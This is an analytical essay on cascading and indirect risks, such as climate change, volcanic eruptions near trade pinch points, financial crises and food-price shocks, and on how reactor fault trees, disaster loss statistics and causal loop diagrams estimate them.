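An analyst can follow only the links that somebody has thought of. If the analyst lists 80% of the real effects at every step, the list covers 0.8⁴ = 41% of the four-step paths and 11% of the ten-step paths. The share of the risk missed may be quite different from the share of paths missed. In the one-sector economy, leaving out a fifth of the knock-on effect lowers the total loss from 2.5 to 1.9 if the true knock-on is 0.6, but from 10 to 3.6 if it is 0.9. Analysts also tend to notice large effects before small ones, so the missed paths tend to carry less of the risk than their number suggests.

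Nuclear engineers have tried harder than almost anyone to list every way a system can fail. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked MIT professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. He proposed to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and add them up. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an adviser at the commission found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared to attempt it yet. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, credits it with introducing risk assessment to reactor regulation.

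The engineers used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and divides at each safety system according to whether the system works. Each route through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree runs backwards from the failure of one safety system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities at each fork of the event tree, and the analyst adds up the probabilities of the routes that end with a melted core. The engineers estimated that each reactor would have about one core melt in 20,000 years of operation.

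Leaving out a single link can make such a calculation badly wrong. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. Now suppose the cables of both pumps run through the same room, and a fire there disables both one time in 1,000. The true probability of losing both pumps is then about 11 times the calculated one. In March 1975, months before the final study came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a mass of cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled the emergency cooling of one reactor.

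In 1978 a group of outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted that no set of trees can be mathematically complete. An analyst can only hope to show that the missing routes add little. In a summary of the review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low but thought the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group also found the study so unclear that outsiders could hardly follow its reasoning, which had badly hampered many attempts to check it. Lewis nevertheless praised the method. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, he said he had no reason to believe the study had overstated or understated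 the risk.

Engineers on the industry's side disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It argued that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and had most likely overstated it by a factor of 12. But it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, in line with the Lewis group's main criticism. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the predictions with the operating record of reactors, cites the same institute's milder conclusion that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

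The accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, six months after the Lewis review. The study had partly anticipated it by finding that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators then worried about. The accident began with a small leak through a stuck valve. But the study's trees mostly covered operators who failed to do something necessary, and at Three Mile Island the operators actively cut back the cooling water. The trees lacked this link, although operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a stuck valve in 1977. Their reactor was running at low power and came to little harm, and nobody passed the warning on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

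*The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had challenged the study before the accident. The group later complained that risk assessments still assumed far fewer worker mistakes than plants recorded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of a successor study in 1989, with separate assessments for five plants.

Reactors worldwide have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so the 1975 figure implies about one core melt. Three such accidents have happened at large commercial plants, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. If the 1975 figure were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. In 2016 the statisticians Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated the actual rate at one core melt in about 3,700 reactor-years, more than five times the prediction. The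 comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study never considered. American reactors have had one core melt in somewhat under 5,000 years of operation. The 1975 figure gives about a one-in-five chance of at least one in that time, so the American record doesn't refute the study.

The estimated total was therefore wrong by perhaps a factor of five, which is respectable for a first attempt, even though the engineers did not foresee the routes the accidents took. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, much as the cable fire at Browns Ferry had disabled several safety systems together. An incomplete list of routes can give a tolerable estimate of the total if the missing routes are no more dangerous than the listed ones. Engineers can check this for a reactor using tests of individual parts and records of thousands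 of small incidents. Few such tests or records exist for the routes from climate change to war.

### People who react

Unlike the pipes in a reactor, people change their behaviour when they see a failure coming. In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's natural gas, and some German industrialists warned of economic ruin if the supply stopped. When it did stop in 2022, households and factories used less gas, importers bought from Norway and elsewhere, and Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas that December. The costs were high, but the government never had to ration gas. An analyst who assumed that industry would depend on gas as it had in 2021 would have predicted much heavier losses.

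Reactions can also make things worse, as when governments respond to expensive grain by banning exports. A general belief that people adapt does not help much, because the analyst has to know which reaction will come first and how strong it will be.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which computer scientists call performative prediction. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers use the predictions, which changes prices, and the new prices go into the next predictions. The Music Lab team tested something similar in 2008 by showing visitors false download counts. According to Epstein and colleagues' summary, some songs became popular because the site showed them as popular, although the best songs recovered in the long run. The false counts also lowered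 the total number of downloads.

A public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose that unrest has a probability of 60% if nobody expects it, and that the government releases more grain the higher the published forecast f is, so that the true probability is

p = 0.6 − 0.5f

Suppose an event has a 60% probability if no forecast is published, and publishing a forecast lowers that probability by half the forecast figure. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because it would lower the probability to 30%. A forecast of 40% would be correct, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that there is always a forecast that stays correct after it is published, as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

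If the government acts only when a forecast reaches some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published. Suppose the probability of unrest is 60% if the government does nothing, and that the government releases enough grain to cut it to 20% whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, because the probability stays at 60%, and any forecast of 50% or higher is too high, because the probability falls to 20%. More data about the harvest would not help, because the forecaster could record the correct figure privately but could not publish it without making it wrong.

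This also makes forecasters hard to judge afterwards. If a government heeds a warning that a drought will cause a famine and prevents the famine, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. An analyst who learns from that record will conclude that such droughts are harmless.

### Forecasting how many instead of which

Geologists cannot say when the next great earthquake will strike, yet engineers design buildings with the help of their figures. The number N of earthquakes per year of at least magnitude M follows a simple rule, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

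log₁₀ N = a − bM

The Gutenberg-Richter law relates the number N of earthquakes of magnitude M or more to magnitude by log₁₀ N = a − bM. The constant a depends on the region, and b is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The world has roughly fifteen earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more and about one of magnitude 8 or more. These rates can be estimated from past earthquakes without tracing how one slipping rock sets off another.

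The same approach works for some social cascades, despite the discouraging evidence above on songs and posts. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades (R² ≈ 0.34), but on average its predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.98). In the Music Lab, Salganik and Watts found that the older visitors produced about as much inequality between hits and flops as the teenagers had, though they chose different hits. The song "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds but came fifth and sixth in the older visitors' two worlds.

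Many decisions require knowing only how often large cascades happen. A government choosing the size of its grain reserve needs to know how often prices double, not which drought will cause it. In principle, an analyst could estimate a hazard's indirect effects of every order, for example by comparing what followed many droughts with what followed many ordinary years. Futerman's point that nobody can trace the paths would then matter much less.

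The method works only if the system stays the same, and even a small change can make its forecasts wrong. Between the first two Music Lab experiments, the researchers changed the order and layout of the songs. The same songs tended to do well in both, with a correlation of 0.93 between their average ranks. But the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.34 to about 0.50. A forecast based on the first experiment would therefore have underestimated the size of the biggest hits in the second.

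Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make this point about the 2008 financial crash. Economic data since the 1980s had been so stable that economists called the period the Great Moderation. Meanwhile, financial firms had become more dependent on one another, so the whole system could now fail even though its recorded fluctuations were small. More data from those years would have made analysts more confident without making them better informed.

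Even in an unchanging system, the largest events are too rare for their frequency to be estimated reliably. Suppose that disasters that kill at least a million people happen once a decade, and that the frequency of larger ones is inversely proportional to the number of deaths raised to some power. A disaster that kills eight billion, 8,000 times as many, would happen about once in 900 years if the power is 0.5, and about once in seven million years if it is 1.5. A few dozen past disasters could easily be consistent with both values. The relationship might also change, or reach a maximum size, somewhere beyond the data. Before 2011, officials assessing the coast near Fukushima expected earthquakes of about magnitude 8. The one that caused the tsunami had a magnitude of 9 and released about 30 times as much energy.

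Humans have never suffered an existential catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about new dangers. If an event has not happened in n years, its rate is probably below 3/n per year, because a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one by now. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the rate of extinction from long-standing natural hazards is probably below about 1 in 100,000 per year. A world with nuclear weapons and global supply chains has existed for only about 80 years, so the same rule gives a limit of nearly 4% per year, which is too high to be reassuring. Even these limits may be too low, since people can only look back on a history that they survived. Taleb and colleagues note that evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful.

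Taleb and colleagues think analysts can avoid this problem by studying how a system is connected. They argue that analysts can establish whether harm could spread worldwide without working out how likely it is to do so. Watts's formula partly supports this view, because analysts can use it without having observed a cascade, but it requires thresholds that nobody knows for governments.

An analyst of the drought story can still use frequencies for the earlier links in the chain. Farmers and statisticians have recorded thousands of harvests and many sharp rises in food prices, and historians have recorded hundreds of riots and civil wars. Data are scarcest for the links with the highest stakes, because wars between great powers are much rarer and there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

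## Whether indirect effects are larger than direct ones

Futerman and Halstead disagree about how much of a hazard's harm comes through later events. In the talk he posted as Deogin, Futerman suggested that the nth-order effects of volcanic eruptions, the Suez blockage and perhaps COVID-19 may be far larger than the direct ones. Halstead holds that problems with larger direct effects generally have larger indirect effects too. Economic models put the damage from 2–3°C of warming at about 5% of world output, which he considers similar to the cost of bad housing regulation or mispriced water. Few people think housing regulation makes nuclear war much more likely, so he doubts that warming does. Futerman said he was "exceptionally skeptical" of Halstead's rule linking direct and indirect effects.

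Both claims could be true. If every hazard did ten times as much harm indirectly as directly, indirect effects would be far larger, but ranking hazards by their direct effects would still put them in the right order. Futerman's claim depends on the ratio of indirect to direct harm being high, while Halstead's depends on that ratio being roughly the same across hazards.

There is little dispute that the existential risk from climate change is more indirect than direct. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about as high as the highest figure he can easily defend for the direct risk, and his upper figure for the indirect risk is a hundred times higher. Ord commented under the talk that he regards climate change as more of a risk factor than a direct risk. But these are judgements about something that has never happened. The cases that have been measured are much smaller, and most were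 measured in money.

### Eruptions near pinch points

Futerman's volcano example comes from work by Lara Mani. Volcanologists rate eruptions on an explosivity index from 0 to 8, and over most of the scale each step means about ten times as much erupted material. Research on global catastrophes has focused on eruptions rated 7 or 8, such as Tambora in 1815, which cooled the climate and ruined harvests in Europe. Mani, Tzachor and Cole argue in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021) that eruptions rated 3 to 6 can now do global damage too, because shipping lanes, air routes and undersea cables converge near certain volcanoes.

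They list seven of these "pinch points". One is northern Taiwan, where ash could close the port and cut the electricity that the chipmaker TSMC needs. Another is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, which at least 17 cables cross. In 2006 an earthquake there set off underwater landslides that broke nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity, and 11 ships took 49 days to repair the damage.

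Their main evidence is a comparison of two eruptions. Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, rated 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010 and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo in the Philippines, rated 6, was 100 times larger but cost about $374 million in 1991, or $740 million in 2021 prices. The smaller eruption therefore cost nearly seven times as much.

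However, the two figures measure different things. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that the flight restrictions cost $5 billion. The $374 million matches a Philippine tally of damage to crops, infrastructure and property in 1991, so it leaves out most later effects, including any harm caused when Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree. Pinatubo also killed more than 800 people, whereas the ash from Iceland killed nobody. The comparison shows that an eruption with very little direct damage can have a large indirect cost, but not that Pinatubo's indirect effects were small.

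Most of the Icelandic loss also came through a short causal chain. Ash drifted over Europe, regulators closed the airspace, and airlines cancelled flights. The loss was large because so many people depended on the same step. A year later a larger Icelandic eruption, at Grímsvötn, led to only about 900 cancelled flights, compared with roughly 100,000 in 2010. The winds were more favourable and the eruption was shorter, but part of the damage in 2010 had also come from European regulators' near-zero tolerance for ash, which they had since replaced with limits on its concentration.

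The trillion-dollar figures in the paper come from models. Mani and colleagues cite a scenario in which an eruption of Merapi in Java, rated 6, closes the airspace of Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore and costs the world up to $2.51 trillion over five years. In another, an eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, costs up to $7.63 trillion. The Merapi figure is 500 times the cost of the 2010 airspace closure, and no eruption has cost close to that much. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* notes that eruptions rated 6 recur only over hundreds of years. According to *No Place to Hide?*, the volume of magma is a major influence on how far direct damage extends, and that damage is most relevant at ratings of 7 and 8. But past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. The cable study reports that several past eruptions broke no cables because none lay nearby,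 and companies have since laid cables in such places.

### Ships that arrived late

In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days. The ship suffered little damage, so Futerman is surely right that the ripple effects were larger than the direct ones. Mani and colleagues repeat a BBC report that the closure cost world trade $6–10 billion a week. The widely quoted figure of $9.6 billion a day, from the shipping journal *Lloyd's List*, was the value of the goods held up rather than the cost of the delay.

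Nearly all of the cargo eventually arrived, so its owners mainly lost time. The economists David Hummels and Georg Schaur estimated that each day in transit costs traders between 0.6% and 2.1% of the value of the goods. Six days of delayed trade at $9.6 billion a day comes to about $58 billion of goods. If they arrived a week late on average, the loss was between $2.4 billion and $8.5 billion, or 4% to 15% of their value. This estimate excludes later congestion at ports, which is hard to separate from the shortages that the pandemic was already causing.

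A much longer disruption began in late 2023, when attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement led most container lines to avoid the Suez Canal and sail around southern Africa. The canal's revenue fell by about 60% in 2024 and freight rates jumped, yet the volume of world trade in goods grew by almost 3% that year. Ships could still deliver goods by the slower, more expensive route.

### Two earthquakes, a hurricane and a mortgage crisis

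For Hurricane Katrina, Hallegatte's model of the Louisiana economy estimated direct losses of $107 billion and total losses of $149 billion. Each dollar of destruction therefore led to about 40 cents of lost production. The model agreed with the available data, but it covers only one state and does not count deaths or the long-term effects on people who never returned to New Orleans.

The evidence is better for the earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in 2011. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues used records of which Japanese firms bought from which others. They found that the damage spread to the suppliers and customers of firms in the disaster zone, and to firms further along the supply chains. They estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by a total of 0.47 percentage points in the following year. That is roughly $29 billion, much less than the direct damage of about $220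 billion.

By contrast, the output lost after the 1999 earthquake in north-western Türkiye may have been worth about five times the damage to infrastructure. *Resilience Pays* (2025), a report by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), puts that damage at $6.5 billion. The economy's productive capacity fell by more than 4% and took six to eight years to recover. If the shortfall started at 4% and shrank steadily over seven years, the lost output adds up to 14% of one year's GDP, or about $35 billion.

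Part of the contrast comes from the method, because the Turkish figure covers seven years and the Japanese one covers one year. Counting only the first year in Türkiye, when GDP fell by 1.5%, gives about $4 billion, which is less than the direct damage. The long-term estimate also relies on a model, and a severe banking crisis in 2001 makes it hard to check. Adding lost output to lost capital counts some of the harm twice, because a factory's value comes from what it will produce.

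Futerman's strongest case is the financial crisis of 2008. In 2009 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, compared losses on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, with the wider losses from the crisis. The mortgage losses were estimated in October 2007 at about $250 billion. The expected loss of world output was $4.7 trillion, about 19 times as much, and stock markets had fallen by $26.4 trillion, more than 100 times the mortgage losses.

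The fall in share prices should not be added to the lost output, since shares are claims on future profits, and most markets later recovered. The figure of 19 is more meaningful, but it was partly a forecast, and it includes the whole recession as an effect of the mortgages. American house prices were falling anyway, which would have reduced spending even if no bank had failed. Still, economists understand the amplification fairly well. Banks had borrowed heavily for short periods to buy securities that few people could value. When lenders withdrew, banks had to sell, which lowered prices, weakened other banks and forced them to sell too. This was a true cascade with a feedback loop, and it had many more steps than the ash cloud's effects.

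### Food prices and unrest

*Systemic Cascading Risks*, a 2022 forum post, presents the food-price shocks of the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine as cascades. World cereal prices rose by 27.3% in a year during the pandemic. Food prices in Tunisia reached their highest level since the Arab Spring, protests followed, and the president suspended normal democratic rule. Then Russia invaded Ukraine. Together, the two countries had supplied nearly a third of the world's wheat and barley exports and 75% of its sunflower oil exports. Indonesia temporarily banned palm oil exports, India banned wheat exports, and Argentina capped its exports of wheat and maize. Sri Lanka defaulted on its debt, and protesters occupied the president's house and drove him from office.

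The export bans are well documented and show that the loop in the drought story does happen. The links to unrest are much less certain, because the post mostly lists events in sequence without testing whether one caused the next. It reports that wheat cost 60% more in June 2022 than in January 2021, but January 2021 was more than a year before the invasion. Sri Lanka's government had cut taxes in 2019 and banned chemical fertiliser imports in 2021, and both decisions damaged the economy before the war. The post blames economic distress for riots in South Africa that killed 354 people, but the immediate trigger was the jailing of the former president Jacob Zuma.

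The choice of unit also changes the answer. The post puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at about 3 million, more than 8,000 times the number killed in those riots. Deaths from hunger could be far more numerous. The post reports a 70% increase in extreme hunger worldwide, but it doesn't estimate how many people died from it, which is needed to compare the pandemic's direct and indirect effects in lives.

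Wheat prices fell back to about their pre-invasion level within half a year, helped by a deal that reopened Ukraine's ports. The political changes lasted longer than the price shock.

### The UN's total

UNDRR makes the largest claim about indirect losses, which covers all disasters together. It puts direct losses in 2023 at $195.7 billion and total losses, including cascading and ecosystem costs, at about $2.3 trillion. Its online summary describes the total as nearly ten times the official direct losses, but the 2023 figures make it almost twelve times.

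Much of the difference has little to do with cascades. The additional costs include displacement, lost ecosystems, estimated risks from rising seas and other costs of climate change, which various UN bodies had calculated separately. A flood that destroys a wetland harms it as directly as it harms a house, and last year's storms did not cause sea-level rise. If the extra trillions came from the disasters in the official figures, the total should be highest in years with heavy direct losses. But direct losses fluctuate with no clear trend, while the total rises from $248 billion in 2000 to $2,287 billion in 2023. The total is therefore better evidence that official statistics omit a lot of harm than that one harm leads to another.

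UNDRR also cites a World Bank study of 132 countries in which $314 billion of lost assets a year leads to $620 billion of lost wellbeing. The second figure is about twice the first because the researchers give more weight to losses by poor households, to whom a dollar matters more than it does to rich ones.

The report's example of the 2023 floods in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna comes closer to measuring how much losses spread beyond the area directly hit. At the worst point, output fell by almost 5% in the region and by about 0.6% in Italy as a whole. The region produces about 9% of Italy's output, so its own losses account for about 0.45 percentage points of the national fall. The remaining 0.15 points, equal to a third of the region's own contribution, presumably came from firms elsewhere in the country.

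### Testing Halstead's rule

The cases with usable figures give very different ratios.

| Event | Direct loss | Later loss | Later loss per $1 of direct loss | Basis for the later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2011 | $220 billion | $29 billion | $0.13 | company records and a model, one year |
| Katrina, 2005 | $107 billion | $42 billion | $0.39 | simulation of one state |
| Türkiye, 1999 | $6.5 billion | about $35 billion | $5 | model, about seven years |
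| Subprime mortgages, 2007–08 | $250 billion | $4,700 billion | $19 | forecast, with the whole recession attributed to the mortgages |

Indirect losses were larger than direct losses in two of the four cases and smaller in the other two, so Futerman is right that they can be larger but would be wrong to assume that they are. The ratio of indirect to direct losses varies by a factor of almost 150 across the cases. Some of that variation comes from differences in what each study counted, but the gap between Japan and the mortgage crisis is too large to be explained that way.

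Halstead's rule can still hold for most pairs of hazards when the ratio of indirect to direct effects varies widely, if direct effects vary even more. Suppose that direct effects and these ratios are independent and both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and that the ratio has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, which roughly fits the four cases. The hazard with the larger direct effect then has the larger indirect effect in 65% of pairs if the standard deviation of direct effects is a factor of three, 75% if it is a factor of ten, and 85% if it is a factor of 100. If two hazards have the same direct effect, the rule can't be used to tell which has the larger indirect effect.

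This is a problem for Halstead's use of the rule. He compares climate change with housing regulation and mispriced water because their direct costs are similar, but the rule gives the least guidance in such cases. It works much better for comparing an asteroid that could kill billions with a local flood.

The rule that larger direct losses bring larger indirect ones is most reliable within a single system. In Hallegatte's model of Louisiana, indirect losses even grow faster than direct ones. The rule is less reliable across systems. When the dot-com bubble burst between 2000 and 2002, technology shares lost about $5 trillion, 20 times the subprime losses, but only a mild recession followed. Most of those shares belonged to investors who could bear the loss, whereas the subprime securities belonged to banks that had borrowed to buy them. Disaster losses that are equal relative to GDP can also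 have different effects. UNDRR reports that Haiti and Tajikistan both lose assets worth 2.4% of GDP a year, but that each dollar lost reduces wellbeing as much as a $3.62 fall in national income would in Haiti, and a $1.30 fall in Tajikistan.

The size of the direct loss also depends on whether it is measured in money or as a share of GDP. In 2023, disasters caused 16 times as much direct loss in North America as in Micronesia, but the loss was 46% of GDP in Micronesia and 0.23% in North America.

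### Shocks that did not spread

Halstead argues that societies routinely cope with bad weather. He says it no longer causes even a local collapse in rich and middle-income countries, and he finds it hard to see how drought could make California or Spain collapse. He also notes that weather disasters killed several hundred thousand people in an average year in the 1920s, compared with tens of thousands recently, although the population has quadrupled. Most of the earlier deaths were an indirect effect of drought, which ruined harvests and led to famine. People have become much better at preventing drought from causing famine.

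Recent figures are consistent with this. According to UNDRR, deaths from all disasters fell from 1.61 per 100,000 people a year in 2005–2014 to 0.79 in 2014–2023. Some of the decline may be luck, since a few enormous disasters, such as the 2010 Haiti earthquake, caused a large share of the deaths in the first period. The number of people affected rose from 1,158 to 2,028 per 100,000, though UNDRR attributes part of this to better reporting.

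Futerman accepts that people have become less vulnerable in some ways but thinks a more connected economy makes them more vulnerable in others. Falling disaster deaths are not enough to tell whether this is true. In Watts's model, a highly connected network absorbs almost every shock but, very rarely, fails nearly everywhere. If the economy behaved the same way, deaths in ordinary disasters would keep falling until one of these rare failures happened.

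The cascades that people remember, however, are a biased sample. More than twenty eruptions at least as large as Eyjafjallajökull have occurred since 1990, and only one closed most of Europe's airspace for days. Merapi erupted in late 2010 with the same rating of 4, close to the busy routes that Mani and colleagues worry about. It killed more than 350 people and disrupted flights to Indonesian cities, but it had little effect on the world economy.

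A fair test starts with a list of shocks, including those with no dramatic consequences, and then looks for their effects. In a 2016 study, the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat did this for major natural disasters in the United States over about three decades. When a disaster hit one of a company's suppliers, the company's sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. The effect was strongest when the supplier made something hard to replace, and it spread to the company's other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit. Shocks therefore commonly spread between firms, but the study measures average effects on companies, not how often such a shock grows into a national or global crisis.

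The bias can be large even if every famous case is described accurately. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally sized shocks each cause 40 cents of later loss per dollar of direct loss, and the remaining one, which becomes famous, causes $19. The average is about 59 cents. An analyst who hears only about the famous shock will overestimate the average by a factor of about 32, but one who ignores it will miss about a third of all later losses. If that shock caused $190 instead, it would account for more than 80% of later losses. Someone worried about existential catastrophe has to care about such rare shocks, but can learn little about them from a sample of ordinary ones.

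### Why the world has not already collapsed

Halstead also used history to argue that the cascade argument proves too much. He asked why, if heatwaves and failed harvests can bring down the global system, the weather disasters of 1980 did not do so, when the world was poorer and less able to adapt. On this argument, he reasoned, the collapse should have come in the 1920s and should be less likely in future. Futerman replied that a tightly connected world economy has existed for less than a century, and that if the chance of such a cascade were only 5% per century, there would be no reason to expect it to have happened already.

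The arithmetic supports him. With a constant risk of 5% per century, the probability of at least one such cascade in t years is 1 − 0.95^(t/100). The table gives this probability for two possible ages of the connected world, 30 years if it began with the trade boom of the 1990s and 80 years if it began after the Second World War.

| Risk per century | Chance of a cascade within 30 years | Chance within 80 years |
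|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 19% | 43% |
| 90% | 50% | 84% |

If someone initially thought a 5% risk of collapse per century and no risk at all were equally likely, 80 years without a collapse would lower the probability they give the 5% hypothesis only from 50% to 49%. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take more than 5,800 years without a collapse. The 80-year record is, however, evidence against a risk as high as 90% per century.

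Halstead's list of comparable problems does little to change this. If each of the eleven carried an independent risk of 5% per century, the combined risk would be 43% per century. The chance of having avoided all of them for 80 years would still be 64%.

A 5% risk of global collapse per century is also compatible with societies surviving nearly every disaster. UNDRR counts 24,433 reports of floods, storms, droughts and extreme heat between 1970 and 2023, or about 450 a year. If the risk were 5% per century and each of these disasters were equally likely to start a collapse, each would have only about a one in 900,000 chance of doing so. Halstead is right that societies routinely survive bad weather, but it doesn't follow that the remaining risk is negligible. The 5% figure has little support, however. Futerman offered it as a hypothetical, and the survival of tens of thousands of disasters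 fits a risk of zero slightly better.

The 1930s are a better test of Halstead's question about the past, because something like a cascade followed the 1920s. A stock market crash and a wave of bank failures turned into a worldwide depression. In Germany, the Nazi vote share rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found that it rose more in towns whose firms had depended on Danatbank, a large bank that failed in 1931. This is good evidence for one link in the cascade, from the banking crisis to Nazi votes. Historians disagree about how much the depression contributed to Hitler's rise and to the war, which killed more than 70 million people. Humanity survived and recovered quickly, which supports Halstead's view of its resilience, but the indirect harm may have been vastly greater than the original financial losses.

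Smaller crises offer another way to check the 5%. Since 1945 at least four have pushed world output about 3% or more below its earlier trend: the slumps of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic of 2020. Cascades explain only part of these losses, since oil prices, high interest rates and lockdowns also did direct damage. Four crises in 80 years make five per century. If losses follow the same kind of power rule as disaster deaths, and losing half of world output counts as a collapse, the probability of a collapse per century is about 26% with a power of 1, 5% with a power of 1.6 and 2% with a power of 2. Four events are too few to show which power is right, and losing half of world output is still well short of extinction.

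## Methods for mapping interacting risks

Past crises are too few to estimate how often one grows into a collapse, so several groups of researchers instead map which systems affect which others and look for combinations that could end in catastrophe. Some draw diagrams without numbers, and others project the world economy to 2075.

### Causal loop diagrams

In a causal loop diagram, arrows join the factors that affect one another. A plus sign on an arrow means the two factors move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing, which means it amplifies an initial change. A loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it counteracts the change. In the drought example, the loop between grain prices and export bans is reinforcing. The loop in which high prices lead farmers to plant more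 is balancing, because it has one minus sign: larger harvests lower the price.

The signs in the diagram do not show which loop is stronger, so the same diagram can describe very different outcomes. Suppose that for every price rise of 1, export bans add 0.5 and extra planting subtracts 0.4. Each pass through the loops then adds 10% of the previous increase, and the initial price rise ends up only 11% larger. If the bans add 0.9 instead, each pass adds 50% and the initial price rise eventually doubles.

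Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, drew a diagram of this kind for climate change, food insecurity and the collapse of societies. They first listed conditions that contribute to collapse, based on the literature on collapse and existential risk. They then used these conditions as stand-ins for collapse and searched for empirical studies of how climate and food affect them in the present day. The arrows, which represent this published evidence, lead from climate damage through farming and food supplies to economic shocks, political instability, starvation, migration and conflict. A thicker line means more studies support the link.

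This way of choosing links keeps out pure speculation, but it favours whatever is easy to study. Dozens of studies may find a weak effect, so a thick line does not necessarily represent a strong link. In 2018 Courtland Adams and colleagues found that researchers on climate and conflict had mostly studied places that were already violent or convenient to work in, rather than those most exposed to climate change. The method also leaves out anything unprecedented. Nobody can have data on how nuclear powers behave when harvests fail on several continents at once, so that link is missing however important it might be.

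Richards's thesis, *Reframing global warming for better risk management*, reports thousands of feedback loops in the diagram and treats them as a sign of fragility. The number alone is weak evidence of fragility because it rises quickly as factors are added. If every factor affects all the others, seven factors form 2,365 loops and eight form 16,064. Many loops may also be balancing or too weak to matter.

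The diagram makes no testable forecasts, and Richards and colleagues suggested quantitative modelling as a next step. Richards and two other researchers later simulated runaway warming with a more detailed version of World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. In the simulation, about six billion people starved by 2100, but it assumed far more warming than current policies imply. In 2020 Gaya Herrington partly tested World3 by comparing it with decades of data. She found a close match with two of its scenarios, one ending in collapse and the other in a milder decline. But the scenarios barely differ before about 2020, so the match cannot show which of them is right.

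### Working backwards from a climate catastrophe

In 2021, S. J. Beard and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed a broader framework, in which climate researchers would start with a possible catastrophe and look for the conditions that could produce it. Climate researchers usually work in the other direction, from emissions to temperatures to damage. Beard and colleagues took their approach from research on nuclear winter, in which scientists first showed that a nuclear war could cause a climatic catastrophe and only then worked out how many explosions it would take.

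The analyst works in three stages:

1. Describe how climate change alters the natural world as a whole, including rainfall, oceans and living things as well as temperature.
2. List the critical systems that people need to survive, and ask how a failure in one could spread. It might spread through nature, through human networks such as trade, or by copying itself, as pests and ideologies do.
3. Ask what would keep people from preventing the failure, from individual biases to weak international institutions.

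One example is what researchers have called a global systems death spiral. In this spiral, the loss of species and fertile soil damages farming. Food shortages then weaken governments and cause conflict. Weak governments stop protecting nature, which damages farming further.

Whether this loop becomes a spiral depends on its strength, and they gave no figures for that. Suppose that a loss of 1% in any of the three systems causes a loss of 0.5% in the next. One trip round the loop then returns 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the original damage, and endless trips add only 14% to the original damage. The damage would grow without limit only if the three figures multiplied to at least 1.

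Beard and colleagues were more concerned about sudden shocks to several regions at once than about average crop losses. Averages hide such shocks and make the food link look weak. Beard and colleagues cite studies that mostly project losses of up to about 20% for major crops at 5°C of warming, while other projections have yields rising by 25% to 150% by 2050. Even the smallest of those gains would cancel a 20% loss, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

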